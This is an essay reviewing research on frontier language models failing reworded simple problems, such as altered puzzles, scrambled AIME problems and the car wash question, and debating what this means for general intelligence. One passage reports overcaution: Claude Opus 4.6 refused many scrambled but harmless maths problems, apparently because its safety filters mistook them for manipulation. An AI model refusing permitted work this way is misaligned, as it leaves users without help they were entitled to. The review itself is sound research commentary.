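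The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest closed model is o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, so the results don't show how today's frontier models would do. Repeating the tests would not settle this, because all of the problems are now on the internet. The evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of reworded problems.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

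The best-known test of this type in 2024 was GSM-Symbolic, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues altered problems from the school arithmetic test GSM8K and tested models as recent as o1-preview and o1-mini. They changed the numbers in some problems and added irrelevant information to others. In a made-up example, a baker makes 24 rolls in the morning and 36 in the afternoon, and the model must find the total, which is 60. Changing the morning's number to 27 should change the answer to 63. Adding that 6 of the afternoon's rolls came out slightly darker should not change the answer, but a model that uses every number in the problem may subtract 6.

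Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that both changes lowered the scores of common models. But changed numbers were never a serious problem for the strongest models. Nezhurina and colleagues found no conclusive evidence in GSM-Symbolic that strong models are fragile, though such evidence would have supported their own case. GPT-4o's success rate hardly varied there.

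Irrelevant information was a more lasting problem. Malek and colleagues generated word problems about people who gain, lose and exchange things, then added 60 irrelevant sentences. They counted a problem as solved if the model succeeded in any of five attempts. Averaged over four settings with different numbers of irrelevant people, the share of problems solved fell from 45 to 36 per cent for o1, from 68 to 39 for DeepSeek-R1, and from 35 to 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they ran with thinking turned off. Each setting had only 20 problems, and these were much more involved than the one about the baker's rolls, but the results clearly show that irrelevant information could still hurt reasoning models in 2025.

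### Scrambled competition problems

When a model fails a problem whose numbers have been changed, the failure can be hard to interpret, because the new arithmetic may be harder. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided this by changing only the text and keeping the mathematics the same. They rewrote the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways, each of which a person could undo with pen and paper. In one, they put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. In others, they reversed the order of the words, alternated the words of two problems and asked for the solution to only one, or wrote the text into a grid so that it ran down one column and up the next. The prompt explained how to undo every change except the double negatives, which needed no explanation.

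OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 3 per cent on average, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Open-weight models did much worse. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights lost 47 per cent and Nvidia's Nemotron-7B lost 53 per cent. Some of the changes reduced open-weight models' scores to zero.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate it. A refusal is a failure for the user, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem.

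The gap between frontier and open-weight models is large, but several features of the test probably make it overstate the difference in reasoning. The open-weight models did worst when a change broke words into separate letters. Language models read text in pieces that usually contain several letters, so splitting words disrupts their reading before any mathematics begins. All of the models did relatively well when the researchers only substituted or added words, which is much closer to ordinary rewording. The researchers also cut answers off at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so a model that uses many of its tokens to unscramble the question has fewer left to solve it.

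Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also varied with the layout of the text. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99 per cent when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65 per cent when the text ran up and down the columns, though a person would find the two layouts about equally tedious.

GPT-5.4's small average loss suggests that a stray clause in a school arithmetic problem would do little harm, since three of the 13 changes mixed an entire second problem into the first. But the prompt in this test told the model which text to ignore, whereas nothing in the school problem warns the reader that the colour of the rolls is irrelevant. The AIME problems had also been public for some time, so a model that recognised one might have remembered the answer.

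### Famous puzzles made easy

Memorisation helped Llama with the published Alice problem, but it can also cause errors. Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed each one slightly to make it trivial. A model that repeats the original puzzle's answer will usually be wrong.

One of the originals concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two counts must both reach zero, which is possible only if they differed by a multiple of 3 at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

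In the easy version, there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. Seeing this doesn't require a proof about multiples of 3. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by working through that proof from the original puzzle and finding that the proof no longer ruled the outcome out. It didn't mention that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair up.

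Four people marked the answers by hand. These are some of the results.

| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

All ten models in the comparison did worse on the easy versions. On 20 of the 97, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's, and GPT-4o did so on 31. If a model answers this way because it guesses that the user mistyped a famous puzzle, it should say so, but some of the answers did not acknowledge any difference.

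To check that the easy versions weren't difficult in themselves, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with new settings and the same logic. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Every model did better once the wording no longer resembled the famous puzzle. GPT-4o rose from 33 to 52 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55 to 66, and o3 from 75 to 80. The models could therefore follow the logic in some cases where they had failed with the familiar wording. The familiar wording does not explain all of the errors, because most models still got a third or more of the rewritten versions wrong.

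On these 64 puzzles, o3 scored 73 per cent on the originals and about the same on the easy versions. That seems to contradict the table, but the marking must have been different. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72 per cent on the 64 originals, so its overall score could not have exceeded about 81 per cent even if it had solved all of the other 33. Scores can be safely compared only within each set of results. On the full set, reasoning models and newer models generally did better on the easy versions, but even o3 got about a quarter of them wrong. The results on the smaller set are less clear, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53 per cent on the easy versions and its thinking version only 36.

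### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through the software company Opper, and only five answered correctly every time.

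Christopher Horrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026), tried a similar question in consumer chat applications, with one run for each setting. In a batch of 51 runs in May, 21 gave the wrong answer. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in exactly the same words. With thinking on, all except GPT-5.4 recommended driving.

Four models that reason independently would be unlikely to produce identical text. Horrocks concludes that the four share a response path, which would make this one failure rather than four. GPT-5.2 also answered correctly with thinking off when Horrocks used it through Microsoft's Copilot, with a longer prompt telling it not to search the web or the user's files. The application and the prompt evidently matter as well as the model.

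Thinking did not always help either. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed with and without it. In April, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, but then treated the question as a riddle and recommended walking. In May it again treated the question as a riddle but kept the right answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all passed in a mode where the model sets how much it thinks. By then the question had been famous for three months, and Horrocks acknowledges that exposure to it in training might explain their success.

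Small changes to the prompt can have a large effect. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the bare question 20 times, and it was wrong every time. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised its score to 30 per cent. Instructions to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised it to 85 per cent. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with those instructions alone. When those instructions were part of longer prompts like those companies use in their products, it was right in none of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

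### Does the model notice that the car has to be there?

A model can recommend driving for a bad reason. It might favour driving whenever someone asks, and it would then pass every test in which driving is the right answer. Li and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of questions that differ in one fact. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. In another pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. For each model they calculated

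S = P(*c* | the hidden requirement applies) − P(*c* | it does not apply)

where *c* is the action that the requirement calls for, such as driving. A model that always chooses the right action scores 1, and one that always drives scores 0. The researchers kept 100 pairs on which human raters largely agreed, fixed them before testing any model, and asked each question seven times.

| | Chooses *c* when it should | Chooses *c* when it needn't | S |
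|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The best models were close to the human raters, who had an advantage because Li and colleagues chose the questions partly based on the raters' answers. All ten models wrongly applied a requirement more often than they missed a real one. This tendency also casts doubt on prompts that seem to fix the failure. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions where the requirement applied but did not improve its S score. The same doubt applies to Jo's results, because driving was always the right answer. In the follow-up, however, all 100 answers with the short prompt mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

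Models still struggled with questions in which an object has to be at the destination. In a broader set of questions, 14 models averaged 61.5 per cent on this type, compared with 82 to 93 per cent on questions with other hidden requirements. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6 per cent.

Li and colleagues also measured how seven open-weight models weigh distance against the purpose of the trip. They made the models answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and calculated

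s(*d*) = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

for distances *d* from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The score is positive when a model prefers walking. For a trip to a coffee shop, it should be positive at short distances and negative at long ones. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance. Instead, the two curves had nearly the same shape, and roughly

s_wash(*d*) ≈ s_coffee(*d*) + δ

with a negative δ. The need to bring the car made walking less likely at every distance, but did not rule it out. Six of the models preferred to walk to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but mainly because it was not very inclined to walk anywhere. For coffee 10 metres away its score was only +0.9. A shift of −2.5 brings that to −1.6, or odds of about five to one in favour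 of driving.

In the car wash experiment, the models' answers changed when the researchers varied the strength of the misleading cue. The models took the requirement into account, but only as one influence among others. This fits the idea that two competing tendencies produced the swings in the Alice results.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,145 questions that rest on an impossible premise, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The questions also contain prices, distances or other numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best and avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 per cent, and eight of the twelve models scored less than 30 per cent.

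These figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote questions whose flaw a strong model had identified and kept the versions that misled it. GPT-5.5 didn't mention the impossible premise in 32.4 per cent of its answers, and in another 21.7 per cent it identified the problem but went ahead anyway. The models did worse when a question contained more irrelevant numbers. When the researchers asked about the premise alone in a sample of the failures, the models often had the necessary knowledge.

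### Gone, reduced or still present

Whether frontier models still fail reworded simple problems depends on the kind of rewording and on whether the model reasons before it answers. The table summarizes the evidence for the strongest models in each set of tests.

| Kind of rewording | Newest frontier models tested | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice problem and its relatives | o1-preview, o3-mini | Present in 2024 | Reduced by early 2025 |
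| Changed numbers in school arithmetic | o1-preview, o1-mini | Nearly gone for GPT-4o in 2024 | Probably gone |
| Irrelevant sentences in word problems | DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Present in 2025 | Present in 2025, probably reduced since |
| Scrambled competition problems | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | Nearly gone for GPT-5.4, reduced for Gemini |
| Famous puzzles made easy | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Present in 2025 | Reduced in 2025 |
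| The plain car wash question | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Present in several GPT models in 2026 | Mostly gone, with exceptions |

Less familiar questions with an unstated premise are hard to place in the last two columns. Li and colleagues left each model at its default reasoning setting, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. It does show that models still failed this way in 2026, though the strongest seldom missed a hidden requirement when choosing between two stated actions.

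When only the numbers in a problem change, the usual method still works, so a model that has learned it can apply it again. An altered puzzle or the car wash question looks like a familiar problem, but the usual answer is wrong, and the model has to detect the difference before skill at calculation can help. Thinking before answering gives the model more chances to detect it, but in April DeepSeek-R1 did so and still recommended walking to the car wash.

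## What a simple failure can show about general intelligence

Frontier models still make some mistakes that few people would make, such as telling someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. Critics of scaling have cited such mistakes to argue that these models will never match a well-educated adult. There are several versions of this argument, some much stronger than others.

### One counterexample

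Marcus compared the reversal curse to the number 9, which refutes the conjecture that all odd numbers are prime. A single failure can similarly refute any claim about what models always do. One finetuned model that can't name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" refutes the claim that models can always reverse a fact they have learned. GPT-4's results on the Alice problem refute the claim that a model will solve every version of a simple problem if it solves one.

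A forecast of general intelligence is a claim that at least one future system will match an adult, so no failure of a present system can contradict it. A critic would need a reason why every later system must fail too. Berglund and colleagues could not rule out that some untried setting would avoid even the reversal curse, and within three years other researchers had found several that did.

A counterexample can also refute a claim about a system that already exists. The definition of general intelligence used here includes storing new information in long-term memory and retrieving it. A model that could never recall a newly learned fact in reverse would probably fall short of most adults on both. In 2023, that was a fair objection to anyone who thought GPT-4 already had general intelligence. But Marcus was arguing against the claim that general intelligence was close. That depended on how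 long the failure would take to fix, which a counterexample can't show.

### A missing component

A simple failure may matter less than its cause. If GPT-4 miscounted a boy's sisters because it lacked a general ability to apply rules, then it should also have failed at harder tasks that need that ability. People can check this prediction against what models did next.

Sceptics disagree about what is missing. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, describes several who have founded companies to supply the missing piece. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that models should learn to predict abstract states of the world instead of words. David Silver, who led research on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, wants systems that learn from their own trial and error instead of from human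 text. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, wants to combine language models with explicit concepts that the system can revise. Cao compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and weights but always has some holes, and doubts that such a model could invent anything truly new on its own.

Mathematics is a good test of such doubts because a proof has to apply rules exactly, and a model can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training text. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

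So if the Alice failures came from a missing ability to reason with rules, the lack did not block harder tasks for long, at least in mathematics. A defender of the argument can reply that the systems of 2026 are not just larger copies of GPT-4, since developers also train them to reason. In that case, the diagnosis may have been right in 2024 even though the forecast was wrong, because developers found a way to supply the missing ability.

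AI's record in mathematics is weaker evidence about reversing facts, because a model can write down the statements it needs and work from those. Even GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its prompt. Models finetuned in the ordinary way still can't reverse new facts stored in their weights, so they still lack something, but this has not kept AI from solving famous problems.

One reason may be that a model missing the link from B to A can often still complete a task, though more slowly, by checking candidates in the forward direction. The tasks most at risk are therefore those where the prompt leaves a very wide range of possible answers, such as remembering an obscure finding that bears on a new problem. Evans had this kind of scientific work in mind when he defended the importance of the curse.

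It is also hard to tell from a model's performance which components it has. Transformer describes a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. Another model learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, although its internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. Its scores on ordinary directions did not reveal that it lacked the coherent map a taxi driver has.

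### A flat curve and two meanings of scaling

GPT-3's accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero at every size tested, so the results gave no reason to expect that making the model larger would help. This is better evidence about scaling than a single failure, because it shows what happened as models grew.

Most of the gap between forward and reversed questions about real facts later closed when models thought before answering. Thinking uses extra computation, which many people also call scaling. Believers in scaling and sceptics can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether scaling largely solved the problem or something else did.

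The sceptic is right about the older meaning of "scaling", since Kaplan's curves do not cover the time a model spends on an answer. Extra writing alone did not narrow the gap for the Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning, so the training method was part of the reason the gap narrowed in other models.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed this ambiguity in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview. He said companies had moved from scaling pre-training to scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and learns from the score. But he said he would not call the reinforcement learning work scaling. If someone finds a new way to train models, he said, it is unclear whether they are scaling or using their resources more productively.

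A week later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, complained that people were using the prestige of pre-training scaling to justify optimism about scaling reinforcement learning. Pre-training had a clean trend across many orders of magnitude, but Patel knew of no well-fitted public trend for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He cited Toby Ord, who had pieced together OpenAI's published charts and estimated that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much computation to produce a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next. The wave of mathematical results came within a year of Patel's essay, so either the estimate was too pessimistic or much of the progress had other sources.

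The flat curve thus counts against the strong claim for scaling if that claim is only about size, but not if it also covers new training methods and longer thinking. But if believers credit scaling with every improvement, whatever its cause, no result can count against the broader claim. A fairer test would finetune a reasoning model on invented facts in one order and vary only how long the model thinks before it answers the reversed questions. A steady rise in accuracy would be evidence for scaling at answering time.

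### How people remember pairs

Berglund and colleagues begin their paper by saying that a person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. The reversal curse is striking largely because of this comparison with people. Psychologists have studied similar questions since the nineteenth century, and their findings vary with the task.

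People recite the alphabet and poems more slowly backwards than forwards. Berglund and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Li and Lewandowsky in which changing the visual layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two may use different mechanisms. The effect is milder when people recall a list of words in any order they like. They are about twice as likely to follow a word with the next one on the list as with the one before it, according to *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (Kahana, 2002). But Berglund and colleagues know of no human ordering effect as stark as GPT-3's complete failure.

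People who learn single pairs of words recall either word from the other about equally well. Kahana had 15 students study lists of 12 noun pairs. Each pair appeared on a screen for two seconds at a time, and the students read it aloud from left to right. After an unrelated task, they saw one word of each pair and tried to recall the other. They succeeded 56.9 per cent of the time when shown the first word and 56.5 per cent when shown the second.

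Equal averages don't prove that memory holds a single two-way link, because two separate links could be equally strong on average. Kahana therefore tested every pair twice, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions, and calculated how well the first result predicted the second:

*Q* = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

Here *a* is the number of pairs a student got right on both tests, *b* the number right only on the first, *c* the number right only on the second, and *d* the number wrong on both. *Q* is 0 if the two results are unrelated and approaches 1 as *b* and *c* shrink. For a student with 50 pairs right on both tests, 40 wrong on both and 5 in each of the other groups, *Q* would be about 0.98. The students' average *Q* was 0.88 when both tests went in the same direction and 0.91 when they went in opposite directions, so success in one direction predicted success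 in the other at least as well as it predicted success on a repeat of the same test.

Aenugu and Huber caution that differences between people and between word pairs can make associations look symmetric when they are not. Someone with a good memory, for example, will tend to do well on both tests even if the two links are separate. Kahana's comparison with repeated tests partly guards against this, but the values of *Q* were all so high that a modest difference would have been hard to detect. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* also reports evidence against symmetry. Participants studied 30 related and 30 unrelated word pairs and took up to eight rounds of tests. For the related pairs, practice could strengthen one direction separately from the other.

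Practice in one direction is the closest human parallel to left-to-right training. In an older method called anticipation learning, people repeatedly see the first word of a pair and have to produce the second. According to Kahana's review, this favours forward recall, probably because learners practise producing the second word but only read the first. In a 1970 experiment by Waugh, people who already knew a set of pairs went through them 15 times in the forward direction and became faster. When they switched to the backward direction, they slowed almost to their original speed, but GPT-3 could not answer reversed questions at all after one-way training.

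Kahana's experiment also differs somewhat from testing a model on a fact stored in its weights. His students saw both words at once and recalled them the same hour, which in some ways resembles a model having the fact in its prompt.

### Monkeys, infants and a chimpanzee

For a comparison with animals, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, tested 55 people and four macaque monkeys without requiring any responses. In the first experiment, the researchers taught four pairs, each made up of a picture and a made-up word presented in a fixed order. Two pairs began with the picture and two with the word, so that neither order would be surprising in itself. The people watched a three-minute video on each of three days.

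The researchers then scanned their brains while showing mostly the learned pairs, along with some mismatched ones. A stronger response to a mismatch means the brain had expected something else. They also showed some pairs in reverse order, half correct and half mismatched, so that the scan itself could not teach the reversed associations.

People showed a surprise response to mismatches in both orders, and van Kerkoerle and colleagues detected no difference between the two. The monkeys needed about 960 further showings of each pair before they responded to mismatches, and then did so only in the learned order. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the words with abstract shapes and linked some pictures to larger rewards. The monkeys now learned from the short training, but again in only one direction. People who rated the pairs after this experiment found the correct pairs almost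 as familiar in reverse as in the order they had studied.

The monkeys' results differed significantly between the two orders, which is stronger evidence than a failure to find an effect. But each experiment used only two or three animals, and a laboratory monkey's life differs from a person's in many ways. The journal eLife's assessment of *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* calls the human evidence solid and the macaque evidence necessarily incomplete. Education doesn't seem to explain the human result, because an earlier study found the same two-way surprise in infants aged four to five months.

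van Kerkoerle and colleagues review similar findings in other animals. Twenty baboons learned pairs of shapes to above 80 per cent accuracy, then fell to 54 per cent when the order changed, where guessing would give 50. The chimpanzee Ai learned numerals and symbols for colours and objects, but at first her trainers had to teach her each association in both directions. One sea lion and one beluga whale did reverse associations without such help. They may have picked up the habit from long training on pairs that went both ways.

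These findings weaken the idea that anything that reasons must reverse what it learns, since monkeys and apes solve many problems without doing so. Reversal also isn't always good reasoning. If A is usually followed by B, seeing A is a reason to expect B, but van Kerkoerle and colleagues point out that inferring A from B is a logical fallacy. People seem to make this inference by habit. It works well for names and labels, where the relation runs both ways, but less well for causes.

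Sceptics can still draw some support from the animal evidence. Humans are the only species known to have general intelligence in the sense used here, and they also reverse associations most readily. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues regard reversibility as a necessary property of symbols. One species isn't enough to show that general intelligence requires reversal, but monkeys aren't a counterexample, because they don't have general intelligence.

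The believer in Dwarkesh Patel's dialogue argued that a larger brain had overcome the flaws of chimpanzee thinking, but did not name any of those flaws. The chimpanzee Ai's trouble with symbols suggests that the reversal curse may be one of them, although she may not be typical. If it is, a close relative of ours fails a test that we pass, which is the kind of example the believer's argument needs.

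It is much less clear that brain size made the difference. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues also list differences in structure, including a bundle of fibres between language areas that extends further in humans than in other primates, and more synapses in the human prefrontal cortex. They suggest that a network specific to humans evolved the ability to reverse symbols. That would be a change of design, which sceptics of scaling have long called for. GPT-3 doesn't support the case for scaling either, since its larger versions did no better on reversed facts.

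One of van Kerkoerle and colleagues' guesses about the mechanism supports the view that the fault can be repaired. After an experience, the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, can replay the sequence of events forwards and backwards. They propose that in humans this replay may have spread to the areas that handle symbols. If they are right, people learn to reverse facts partly by practising them backwards, so training a model on backward text is less of a cheat than it first seemed.

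### Generalizing worse than people

Some people who still doubt scaling don't rely on any particular trivial question. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. His example was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

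Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models resembled the first. He suspected that developers choose training tasks with the tests in mind, which would raise scores without making the models equally good at other work. He said that evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for that explanation, so people may have a better way of learning.

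The reversal experiments support part of this. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues' volunteers learned a pair from a few minutes of video and recognised it in reverse, whereas GPT-3 could not produce the reverse of a fact after training on 30 wordings of it. The tasks differ, though, because recognising a pair is easier than recalling half of it. Left-to-right training also has a specific weakness with reversed facts, so poor performance on them need not mean equally poor generalization elsewhere.

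The Alice results fit his comparison of the students better. Nezhurina and colleagues finetuned a small Llama model on the Alice template, and it learned that problem but not a closely related one, much like a student who has only drilled for the test. This result doesn't show that frontier models learn everything this way, and neither set of experiments measured how much data people and models need to reach the same skill.

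Sutskever also doubted that increasing the scale of models 100 times would transform everything. The flat curve for invented facts is consistent with his doubt, but larger models did do better on real facts and the Alice problem. These failures therefore don't show whether his forecast is right in general.

### Learning on the job

Patel made a related argument in December 2025. AI companies were paying for large numbers of training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that general intelligence was not imminent if they weren't. His standard for general intelligence was the ability to automate 95 per cent of knowledge work, and he still expected models to meet it within a decade or two.

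Patel illustrated the problem with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next small task will be something else. Nobody wants to build a training program for each small task, whereas a human worker learns from a few comments and some experience.

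Patel considered the objection that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for browsers and other standard tools, but thought most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

Because of the reversal curse, a model finetuned on a company's records may be unable to answer reversed questions about them. Ordinary finetuning is therefore a poor way for a model to learn on the job.

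It is not the only way, however. A model can keep notes and reread them when needed, and it has little trouble reversing a fact in its prompt. It can also write out the implications of what it has learned and train on those, as Gemini did in Lampinen's experiments. The curse shows why developers need such methods, but it doesn't show that the methods will fall short. It is also irrelevant to recognising macrophages, which is a skill and not a fact that can be reversed. The Alice problem hardly bears on Patel's argument, because the question contains everything a model needs.

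### Tasks without an answer key

By late 2026, AI's success in mathematics had drawn more attention to another contrast, between what AI can do on tasks with verifiable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see this gap widening. They consider the technology transformative but expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of its effects more than the models' abilities do, so their outlook doesn't depend on models failing at simple tasks.

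Such a gap would not be surprising, given how developers train reasoning models. Transformer explains that models practise on problems with clear right answers, such as programs and proofs, and that software checks the results and rewards success. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding has come from this training. Nobody can write such a checker for a task where people disagree about what a good result is.

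Reversed questions and the Alice problem are not evidence for the gap, because a short program could check the answers to both. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, as they can on mathematics. If anything, these problems show how quickly such a weakness can shrink once developers can measure it.

The car wash question is a little closer to open-ended work, because the model has to notice without being told that the car's location matters. People working on real projects often have to notice unstated requirements too. But the question still has a right answer, and a model could learn to give it without getting any better at deciding what matters in a research plan or a business strategy. To find out whether models are falling behind on such work, researchers will have to give them that work and have experienced people judge the results.
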